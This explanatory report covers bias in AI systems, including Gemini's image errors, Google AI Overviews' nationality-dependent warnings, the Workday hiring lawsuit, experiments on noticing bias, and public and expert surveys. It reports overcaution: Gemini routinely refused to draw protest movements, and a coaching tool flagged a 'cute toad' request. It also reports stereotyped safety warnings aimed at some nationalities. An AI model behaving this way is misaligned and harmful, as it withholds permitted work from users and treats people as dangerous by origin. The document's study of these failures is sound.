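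Google said it had tried to make Gemini show a range of people, and that Gemini sometimes did so where a range made no sense, according to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. A developer can get a model to show a range of people by adding instructions to a user's request or by training the model further. Nobody can tell from the pictures alone which method Google used, but either way the cause is a decision the developer made after the initial training.

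The generated pictures also support this explanation. Photographs of German soldiers from the Second World War overwhelmingly show white men. A model that copied this pattern would draw white soldiers, and one that amplified it would draw even fewer soldiers of colour than the photographs show. The model instead drew more, so something other than the main pattern in the data must have caused the error.

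Training data still played an indirect part, because developers add corrections to offset the imbalances that image generators tend to repeat from their data. For example, only 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion drew were women. Google's correction failed because it did not distinguish between requests that call for different baselines. There is a reasonable case for showing varied people when a user asks for an engineer, but the historical record is the obvious baseline when a user asks for a German soldier in 1943.

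Gemini was also so cautious that it routinely refused requests about protest movements. When the Associated Press tested it, it would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, blamed Gemini's pictures on racist "programming" at Google. He and Google agreed, in effect, that the company's design was the cause and not the training data, but the pictures are not evidence of the hostile motive he alleged.

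### Gemini's warnings in 2026

The next Gemini controversy involved the more familiar kind of stereotype, and its cause is much less clear. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, gave very different advice depending on which group people said they were alone with. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door and call the emergency services.

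Similar searches about Indians and Pakistanis also led to emergency advice, while a search about a Briton led to a suggestion to make tea. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a French comedian's video in which an Italian was associated with charm and lively conversation, and an Algerian with danger and the police. The pattern had exceptions, such as the answer for a Haitian, which was that nationality made no difference.

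Google acknowledged on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. It maintained that answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group. By 26 August the same searches produced neutral answers or requests for more context.

Google also gave a partial explanation, which is available only second-hand. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* that Google told *Futurism*, Tangermann and Christian's publication, that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. Drecksler adds that a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning after searches about nationalities had become neutral. That result is hard to attribute to prejudice about foreigners and suggests that a crude safety rule did play a part.

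However, a rule triggered by "alone" cannot be the whole explanation, because the searches about Britons and Italians contained the same word. The system responded differently depending on the nationality, possibly because of an association from pre-training, later safety training, or the web pages it consulted. AI Overviews draw on online sources, so a model with no strong association of its own could still repeat one from a page it retrieved.

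Some evidence suggests the problem extended beyond Google's search system. The French technology publication *Next* tried similar prompts on the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. Hajdari reports that all three responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones and treated Roma people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude did so only after *Next* rephrased the statement as a direct question. The three companies' models may share this stereotype because it is common on the web, but similar post-training could also contribute.

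Google's quick correction does not show what the cause was either. The company could hardly have pre-trained a new model in under a week, so it probably changed a filter, an instruction or another late stage of the system. Such a change can hide an association that came from the training data. To find the source, Google would need to run the same searches with the safety rule turned off, then without the web pages, and then on the base model. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026) connects the episode with StereoTales, the study of stories in ten languages, and notes that such stereotypes are harder to explain and control than they appear.

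### Mobley v. Workday

In a California lawsuit, Derek Mobley and other plaintiffs claim that Workday's recruitment software discriminates by race, age and disability. They added a claim of sex discrimination in 2026. More than 11,500 organisations use the software. Mobley alleges that he has applied for over 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using its screening features and was rejected every time.

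According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Mobley alleges that the tools reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data. He says that some algorithms learned only from a company's current employees and therefore favour similar people, much as Goodman described at Amazon. He also alleges that one tool can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday replied, without offering evidence at that stage, that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features.

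The court has let the case against Workday proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true. In July 2024 it held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, so they can sue Workday itself. In May 2025 it let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, a step that required only substantial allegations, a standard close to plausibility. More than 15,000 have joined. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the court allowed claims under California law to continue but granted other parts of Workday's motion to dismiss.

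The court has also separated what Workday's AI does from what employers do with it. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains the court's comparison with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. The age claim therefore covers only people whose applications went through Workday's own AI features. Whether employers' preferences caused any disparity is a question for a later stage.

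On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court not to let the plaintiffs sue as a class and to break up the group of older applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two different firms built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. If so, bias in one feature's data would be weak evidence of bias in the other two.

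Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. It also notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence that the software is fair, since most job applications fail anyway. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, both at employers that used the features and at those that did not.

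The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for such a test. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled those records. Some outside organisations that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had already said that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. In July the court confirmed that Workday did not have to provide the records, which are in password-protected accounts that its contracts forbid it to access freely.

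As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that the software treats any group worse, and there is no public evidence that its training data caused such a bias. The court will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. Even a final ruling for the plaintiffs might not establish whether the training data caused a bias. To win the age claim on the ground of unequal effects, they have to show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it, but they do not have to show why the software behaves as it does.

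### How cases come to light

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often training data causes bias, because people have to notice a bias before they can investigate it. Anyone could see that an image of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform was historically wrong, or type a nationality into Google and compare the answers. An applicant whom a model ranks slightly lower because of their name sees only a rejection, and cannot tell whether another name would have changed the result. Famous cases therefore probably under-represent gradual or widespread biases, even if those biases affect more people.

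The chance of finding the cause also depends on who has access to the system or its data. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare an algorithm's scores with patients' health, and the team that studied the news tagger knew which articles it had learned from. The public learned of the problem at Amazon only because insiders spoke to a reporter. In both Gemini episodes, most of what is known about the cause comes from Google, which had an interest in how people understood it.

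Companies may have better evidence that they never publish. Workday tested one of its disputed features for bias, but the magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney–client privilege protects the results. The company's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend that other companies using AI in hiring also put their lawyers in charge of bias testing, so they can keep the results confidential.

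## Experiments on whether people notice bias

Google changed its AI Overviews in August 2026 after a Reddit user noticed warnings about particular nationalities. If people reliably noticed bias, complaints like this one would reveal many faults that developers miss. Researchers can use surveys to measure how much AI bias worries people, but to find out whether people recognise it, they have to show them a system with a known bias and ask what they see.

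### White faces for happy, Black faces for unhappy

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar describe three online experiments with 769 people in total. They built 12 versions of a prototype emotion detector and showed participants some of its supposed training images. In one version, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. Skin colour predicts the label in these images as well as a smile does, so a model trained on them could treat it as a sign of mood and might classify a smiling Black person as unhappy.

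Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments. The first linked race to emotion. The second left out some racial groups, for example by using only white people for both emotions. The third compared five sets of images: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, so the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white people for the third.

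Participants then said whether the system treated every racial group equally. Across the three experiments, most reported no bias. They usually noticed bias only when the researchers showed them the system performing well on white faces and badly on Black faces. According to Chen, people who saw such results judged the system by them and ignored the training images.

Black participants recognised the bias in the data more often than white participants did, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Concern about how the images portrayed their own group seems to explain this better than a general skill at spotting unbalanced data, which should have led them to object just as readily to a set with no Black faces. However, the third experiment divided its participants among ten combinations of race and image set, so each combination probably contained only a few dozen people.

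Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". But participants were asked how the system treated people, not about the images. To see a problem, they had to notice that race and emotion went together and realise that a model would learn the connection. Some may have noticed the pattern and thought it harmless. A short explanation of how models learn might help those people, but it would be less help to anyone who had not noticed the pattern.

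### Telling users about the data

A written description of the data, such as "90% of the happy faces are white", may help people notice bias better than a display of photographs because they don't have to count the faces themselves. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, cite an earlier study in which users could not tell racially balanced images from unbalanced ones and rated both as equally biased. They also cite Anik and Bunt, who found that showing users the demographics of training data can help them identify bias.

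Information about training data and the people who labelled it can also reassure people too easily. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that participants who saw signs of racial diversity in the data or among the labellers expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. This added trust is useful only if the diversity makes the system fairer, and a company could truthfully advertise its diverse labellers while selling a biased model.

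In their own experiment, which varied the accuracy of labels, Chen and Sundar told 430 people that a system called Emotion Reader had learned from nearly 10,000 faces labelled by volunteers. In fact there was no AI, and the researchers had chosen every answer in advance. Some participants saw a sample in which all the labels were right, and others saw one in which half were wrong. Most participants then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

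Accurate labels raised people's rating of the data's credibility by 3.15 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The next table shows how that rating related to cognitive trust (trust in the system's competence and reliability), measured on the same scale.

| Results that participants saw | Trust if the data seemed less credible | Medium | Trust if the data seemed more credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
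| Unbiased | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Biased | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

People who had seen biased results rated the system low whatever they thought of its data, but those who found the data credible still felt more warmly towards the system, and were more willing to act on its advice, than those who did not. Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* reports that biased results did not reduce people's emotional connection to the system or their wish to use it again. These two kinds of trust were low, averaging 2.59 and 3.06 out of 7, but Chen and Sundar see a danger that people will rely on a system after it has made obvious errors.

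Many people were unsure even when the bias was blatant. Those who saw the biased results rated the system's racial bias 4.07 out of 7 on average, close to the midpoint, while those who saw the unbiased results rated it 1.70. Some caution is reasonable after seeing only four faces, because a system that makes two mistakes at random among two white and two Black faces will make both on the Black faces one time in six.

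Together, the two face experiments suggest a risk in disclosing training data. If a set contains only happy white faces and unhappy Black faces, every label can still be correct. A company that showed people a sample of such a set would probably gain their trust because the labels were accurate, and most viewers would not notice that race was linked to emotion.

### Coaching people as they write prompts

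Another approach is to warn people while they use a system. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, built an image generator that comments on a user's request before drawing anything. In an example from Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026), a user asked for beautiful girls in a forest. The tool warned that the request reinforced the idea that female beauty is mainly physical, and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

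The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to inclusiveness coaching, coaching on writing more detailed prompts, or no coaching. Everyone then asked for a picture of a character and answered questions about the experience. People who received the inclusiveness coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than people who received no coaching. They were also more confident than both other groups that they could write effective prompts.

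Participants found the tool less helpful and more frustrating with coaching than without it. Some resented what felt like a reprimand, and others complained that the tool criticised their prompts and then drew biased pictures anyway. It also issued a warning about a request for "a cute toad". Coaching on detail frustrated people too, so part of the frustration probably came from the interruption and not from the subject of bias. The team proposes tailoring the warnings to the request and letting users turn them off, but the people who do so may be the ones least inclined to think about bias.

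The benefits are less certain than the drawbacks because they were self-reported. Someone who has just read a warning about bias will naturally report being more aware of it, but may still fail to spot it in the next picture. Coaching also led people to think more about their prompts, and people who thought more about them trusted the system more and believed more strongly that they trusted it the right amount. That belief could be wrong, particularly if the pictures are still biased.

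Users' preferences can also work against such a tool. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that participants wanted the people in their pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes unintentionally reinforced stereotypes. An image with no visible sign of disability might be truer to many disabled people's lives, but a user could reasonably think the generator had ignored the request.

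### Judging an algorithm and a person for the same act

People who do recognise discrimination may react differently when a machine is responsible. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested this in eight studies, mostly with a story based on Amazon's recruiting tool. In the story, a fictional company called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers because their applications get low ratings. Half the participants read that an algorithm gave the ratings, and half read that a human-resources specialist did. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 100 from four of the studies.

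| Rating | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| It, or the specialist, discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| The decisions were objective | 51 | 25 |
| Prejudice was the motive | 54 | 72 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company | 65 | 60 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

Bigman and colleagues call the weaker reaction an algorithmic outrage deficit. They also found it in stories about race and age, and in a British sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the population, where the gap was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Men in that sample were clearly less outraged when an algorithm was responsible, while women's outrage fell less and the drop was statistically uncertain. The researchers treat the difference between men and women as exploratory, but it resembles the finding that Black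 participants were more alert to unhappy Black faces.

The deficit did not extend fully to the company. Before they read about any discrimination, people were angrier at AeonTech for using an algorithm to screen applicants (24 points) than for using a person (11). News of discrimination then raised their anger at the company by 41 points if it had used an algorithm and 49 if it had used a person. The final levels, 65 and 60, did not differ significantly, so an employer can't count on avoiding blame by automating its decisions. In another study, however, participants who compared two companies side by side judged the one with the discriminating algorithm slightly less harshly. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm, rather than its staff, had favoured women.

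Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does because they see the algorithm as less capable of disliking women. One test supports this well. When participants read that the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, they were as outraged at the algorithm as at a human recruiter. Outrage was lower when the company treated women and men equally. Another test fits the explanation less well, because describing the algorithm as humanlike made people see more prejudice in it but didn't change their outrage, perhaps because a humanlike machine also seems easier to forgive.

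The participants, all men, may have rated legal liability lower partly because they understood the question correctly. The researchers told them that the lawsuit required proof of intent, and an algorithm gives less direct evidence of intent than a prejudiced recruiter does. The study did not ask about claims based on unequal effects, like the one open to older applicants in the Workday case, where proof of intent is not required.

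Ignorance of technology doesn't seem to explain the deficit. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their reactions to the algorithm and to the person. The employees were still very angry in both cases, averaging 6.2 out of 7 for the algorithm and 6.6 for the person. Whether the discrimination came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference to how strongly they thought their company should apologise, investigate or try to hire more women.

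In a short additional study, 183 people rated how much they agreed with three explanations for an algorithm's discrimination: it copied earlier decisions, it followed its programmers' beliefs, or it made decisions of its own. They agreed with all three about equally, although researchers would usually consider copying past decisions the most likely explanation for a system like Amazon's. This fits the finding that people rarely look for the source of a bias in the training data.

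The deficit may also depend on the details of the story. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people in which the same discriminatory act seemed more sexist when an algorithm carried it out. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between teams does not explain the contradiction. The experiment with the programmers suggests that people may judge an algorithm by what they imagine about its makers. People who picture a male-dominated technology company might well see more sexism in its software than in an unknown recruiter.

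### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Çeliktutan, Cadario and a colleague at Boston University asked participants to make a series of decisions that could reveal racism, sexism or ageism, and then to judge how far bias had influenced their own decisions and those of an algorithm. According to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, some of the algorithms were real, but in other cases the researchers showed participants their own choices and said an algorithm had made them.

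People saw more bias in their own choices when they believed an algorithm had made them. Since the choices were theirs in both cases, only that belief can explain the difference. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that the effect remained when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching another person's judgement of the same decisions, which makes it less likely that they knew about their bias but were unwilling to admit it. Women and Black participants showed the effect too.

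Participants were as good at seeing bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions as in other people's decisions. The important difference is therefore between oneself and others, including algorithms. This does not contradict the outrage studies, because those compared an algorithm with a stranger, and because a person can see clearly that an algorithm's decisions are skewed without being very angry about it.

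Participants were more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them, which may have a practical use. A developer could show the workers who label training data a summary of their own labels in the form of a model's output and let them revise it. This might remove some prejudice before a model learns it, but only where people recognise the bias as wrong. It need not involve deception, since the effect also appeared with real algorithms.

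### How a small bias can grow

In all these experiments, the researchers asked people to judge a system. But a biased system can also change the judgements of people who are not thinking about bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people.

Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad. The researchers measured bias as

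bias = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ − 0.5

where Cᵢ is 1 if the answer to group i is "more sad" and 0 if it is "more happy", and n is the number of groups. The participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 0.03. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on all 5,000 answers and let 50 new people use it. The newcomers first gave their own answer to each group, then saw the model's answer and could change theirs.

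| Stage | Share of groups judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% |
| First participants | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New participants before they met the model | 49.9% |
| New participants while using it, first answers only | 56.3% |
| The same, in the last of six rounds | 61.4% |

The model enlarged the bias because the human answers were noisy as well as biased, matching the truth only 63% of the time. When the researchers instead used correct labels and changed just enough of them to create a three-point bias, the model's bias was also three points. When they used random labels with the same bias, the model called every group sad, because "sad" was slightly more common in the labels and the model always chose the likelier answer, as in greedy decoding.

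The new participants had learned the model's bias over 300 trials. They were not simply copying it, since the figures count only the answers they gave before they saw the model's answer. The bias did not grow in the same way when people replaced the model. Participants who had studied the first participants' answers judged 54.8% of groups to be sad, about the same as the first participants had. Another 50 people then saw the second set of participants' answers and ended at 51.5%, not significantly different from their starting point of 50.6%.

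Both the model's answers and the belief that answers came from an AI influenced participants. When participants saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person, their share of "sad" answers rose to 55.3% by the last round. When they saw human answers but thought they came from an AI, it rose to 54.6%. Both figures are well below 61.4%. People also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person.

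A second task showed that people can be unaware of this influence. 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots in a cloud were moving right, with help from an algorithm that was accurate, biased or randomly wrong. The biased algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points and raised people's estimates by about two. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The researchers measured equally large effects from these two algorithms, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

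Glickman and Sharot also tested whether pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion affect a social stereotype. When they asked it for a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures, which appeared for only 1.5 seconds at a time, and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

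The pictures clearly changed people's choices, but it is less clear that they increased people's errors. The researchers accept that their question has no definitive right answer, and participants may have treated the pictures as a hint about what the question meant. Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment with search pictures and workers' ages somewhat supports the idea that such images affect beliefs.

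The word "loop" in the paper's title also slightly overstates what the experiments tested, which was bias passing once from people to a model and then to new people. Nobody trained a second model on the new participants' more biased answers to see whether the bias would grow again. It plausibly would, since models can enlarge some biases when they train repeatedly on their own text, but people's other sources of information might limit the growth. For example, the new participants had lost their initial bias through practice before they interacted with the model.

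### From laboratory tasks to everyday use

Ordinary users almost never see a model's training data, so failing to notice a skew in it has little direct effect on them. This failure matters more for people who could inspect the data, such as journalists, officials and companies that buy AI systems. Most participants in these experiments had no special training, and an expert with time to count the faces would presumably do better.

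Everyday users have to judge by results, as most participants did, but real results are rarely as clear as those in the experiment. The fake emotion detector misread every Black face it was shown, whereas the hiring model in the earlier example selected 52% of the résumés under the name Emily and 48% under the name Lakisha. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test, someone would need about 2,450 independent decisions for each name. A recruiter who sees a few dozen decisions has almost no chance of noticing the gap, however attentive they are.

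In other respects, people may be better at noticing bias outside the laboratory. Someone whose job or reputation is at stake has more reason to examine a system closely than a participant who spends ten minutes on a survey for a small payment. Users can also compare answers with one another, as they did with Google's summaries about different nationalities.

Biased output could influence people more or less in daily life than it did in the experiments. People may use an AI system for years rather than for 300 quick trials, but they also meet real financial managers and read other sources. Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long the effect lasts. They suggest testing whether greater awareness of bias would reduce the effect. The coaching experiment did not test this, because it recorded how aware people said they were and not whether the pictures still changed their judgements.

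## Surveys that compare the public with AI experts

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, put many of the same questions to the American public and to AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports that 55% of each group were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. This agreement is surprising because the two groups disagreed about most other subjects, but it is hard to interpret.

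### How Pew found its experts

For the public survey, Pew questioned 5,410 adults in August 2024 from a standing panel that it recruits mainly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. The response rate was 3%, counting the many people who never joined the panel and those who dropped out at later stages. Pew weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population in age, education, race, party and other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater interest in public affairs among people who agree to join a panel.

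There is no complete list of AI experts in the United States, so McClain and colleagues compiled their own from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, to business events such as a summit on AI in finance. Three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) are largely about fairness, ethics or access. The researchers identified 8,377 people, found email addresses for 7,933, and received 1,013 completed surveys between August and October 2024, a response rate of 12%.

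The experts' answers were not weighted, because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession. The results therefore describe only the experts who replied. Of those, 74% were men, 50% were Asian and 2% were Black. Two thirds worked at a college or university, 21% worked for a private company, and 40% were still students. "AI experts" here mostly means academic researchers, many of them early in their careers.

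### Equal worry about bias

The next table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about each of seven possible problems. Some figures are sums of rounded percentages, so they could be off by a point.

| Possible problem | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 60% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
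| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias. It ranked narrowly last of the seven problems among the public but fourth among the experts, well ahead of job losses. On average, 64% of the public and about 51% of experts were highly concerned about each of the other six problems, so concern about bias was nine points below the public's average and about four points above the experts'. The shared 55% could reflect a public that is uneasy about AI in general and experts who are fairly relaxed about AI but single out bias as a real fault.

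Other answers support this reading. When asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, while 11% of the public and 47% of experts were more excited than concerned. The public also felt slightly more strongly about bias itself, with 29% extremely concerned and 26% very concerned, compared with 23% and 32% of experts.

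Among the experts, women were far more worried about bias than men were. McClain and colleagues list bias, data misuse and inaccurate information as the concerns on which men and women in the field differed most. Among the public, most gender differences on these questions were minimal.

This affects how closely the two groups match, because there were more than three men for every woman among the experts. If, hypothetically, 70% of the women and 51% of the men were highly concerned, the combined figure would be 55%, but with equal numbers of men and women it would be about 60%. The public sample has roughly the same balance of men and women as the country. Whether experts worry about bias as much as the public does, or more, therefore depends partly on the proportion of women among them.

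### Whose views AI designers take into account

Pew also asked how well the people who design AI programs take account of the experiences and views of six groups. In the table, "well" combines "very well" and "somewhat well", and "not well" combines the two negative answers.

| Group | Experts: well | Experts: not well | Public: well | Public: not well | Public: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
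| Men | 75% | 8% | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| White adults | 73% | 7% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 28% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Women | 44% | 38% | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Black adults | 27% | 52% | 19% | 38% | 42% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 52% | 17% | 39% | 44% |

The public and AI experts both think designers consider men more than women and white people more than other racial and ethnic groups. The public's figures are much lower throughout, partly because about four in ten people were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 33% of the public and 34% of experts think designers consider Black adults well, and the two groups' figures for Hispanic adults are almost as close. The same calculation gives a wider gap for white adults and men, whom about 90% of experts and 67% of the public think designers consider well.

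So a third of the Americans with an opinion think that designers neglect even white people and men. Some of them may believe that technology companies pay little attention to anyone. Between 2021, when Pew first asked the question, and 2024, the share of the public who answered "well" fell by roughly six to nine points for all six groups. This supports that explanation, because if people had only become more aware of racism and sexism in AI, the figures for white adults and men should have fallen less.

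Answers also differed by gender and race. Among experts, 50% of men and 27% of women thought AI designers took women's views into account well. Among the public, 33% of men and 22% of women thought so. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to say that designers neglect Black people's views (46% vs. 37%).

These questions are about designers, but most of what a model learns comes from people who had no part in designing it. A company with a representative team could still train its model on unrepresentative data. Some experts made this point in 30 follow-up interviews. One said that most training data comes from the internet and reflects wealthy Western countries, and that people are wrong to imagine "a malicious computer scientist embedding racism and sexism into the model". The same expert called the result "completely unintentional". Even if developers don't intend the bias,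 they still choose the data.

Another expert asked an image generator for a Black family around a table and got a series of pictures in which everyone looked biracial. This expert attributed the problem to the unconscious biases of the people who create the information. Pew interviewed 30 experts, chosen for variety, so the interviews cannot show how common either explanation is. They do show that some experts readily connect bias with training data. Pew did not ask the public where bias comes from, so the experts' answers cannot be compared with the public's.

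### What Pew asked in 2026

Pew's more recent surveys show that Americans now use AI much more but don't view it more favorably. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from a third in the summer of 2024, although the question's wording had changed. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% too slowly.

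Adults under 30 used AI the most, but they were also the most likely to expect it to harm society. Two thirds of them used chatbots, and 48% expected harm. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that young adults' concern was still rising and that jobs were among their worries. About half of all Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in 2024.

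Gottfried and colleagues published no questions about bias, though Pew held some of the survey's questions back. The published questions covered the speed of AI's progress, the security of personal information, and confidence in the government and in companies. Some of these subjects are related to bias. For instance, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. But someone could distrust a company because of how it handles private data without ever having thought about prejudice in its models.

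Bias in AI has already affected patients, as the algorithm that used cost as a measure of need showed. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 60% were uncomfortable with using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. The main findings cover human oversight, patients' health, access to care, privacy and the relationship between patients and doctors, but not bias. The 55% figure from August 2024 is therefore a better guide to public worry about bias, even though it predates much of the growth in chatbot use.

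### Consent, benefit and harm in a European sample

Pew's experts and public all lived in the United States. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared practitioners with the public in a mostly European sample. They counted both academics and people in industry as practitioners. In 2025 they invited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's questionnaires. They removed self-described practitioners who rated their knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. The final sample was 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public.

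Loakman and Lin used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. More than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew's surveys for using a panel, which they say creates a substantial response bias. Their own survey is more exposed to that bias, because Pew invites people at random and weights the answers, whereas people who follow a Reddit link to a survey about AI probably feel more strongly about AI than most people do.

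The survey had no question about bias, but it had one on whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% were against this and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. The paper treats the answers as opinions about copyrighted work, but the question did not mention copyright. Its examples were social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, so some people may have been thinking of their privacy and others of artists' income.

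Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it a burden to obtain permission, and that they have a conflict of interest because free data can help their careers. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test either. Still, nearly two thirds of the practitioners surveyed opposed a practice that much of their field depends on.

A consent rule would also affect bias, because it would change whose writing models learn from. If companies could use only text whose writers had agreed, the corpus would over-represent people who are easy to contact, who trust AI companies or who need the money. It might also lose much of the abuse that people post anonymously. Nobody can tell whether the result would be more or less prejudiced than today's corpora, and people who answer a question about consent have probably not considered this effect on bias.

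To compare the two groups' full range of answers, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs every practitioner with every member of the public. The test produces a number, U, from which one can calculate how often the practitioner in a pair gave the more favourable answer, counting ties as half:

P = U / (n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and P would be 50% if the groups did not differ. For the question on whether companies should get consent before using people's data, P is 10,205 / (76 × 212), or 63%. For a question about AI's present effect on society, it is 71%. The groups overlapped a good deal on both questions, but they differed more on whether AI is doing good than on consent.

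The answers about society were gloomy, especially from the public.

| Answer | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% |
| Its long-term effect will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| Its long-term effect will be positive | 33% | 10% |
| AI brings no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |

Practitioners were about two to four times as likely as the public to see a benefit from AI in research, health care, education, entertainment and creativity. Both groups were most negative about AI's effect on the reliability of information, which was also the top concern of Pew's experts.

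Pew's respondents were more hopeful. In 2024, 56% of the American experts and 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years. The other survey's later date, European sample, shorter period of about ten years and self-selected respondents could all help to explain the difference, but their effects can't be separated. It is safer to conclude that practitioners are more optimistic than the public, because this result appears in both surveys despite their different methods.

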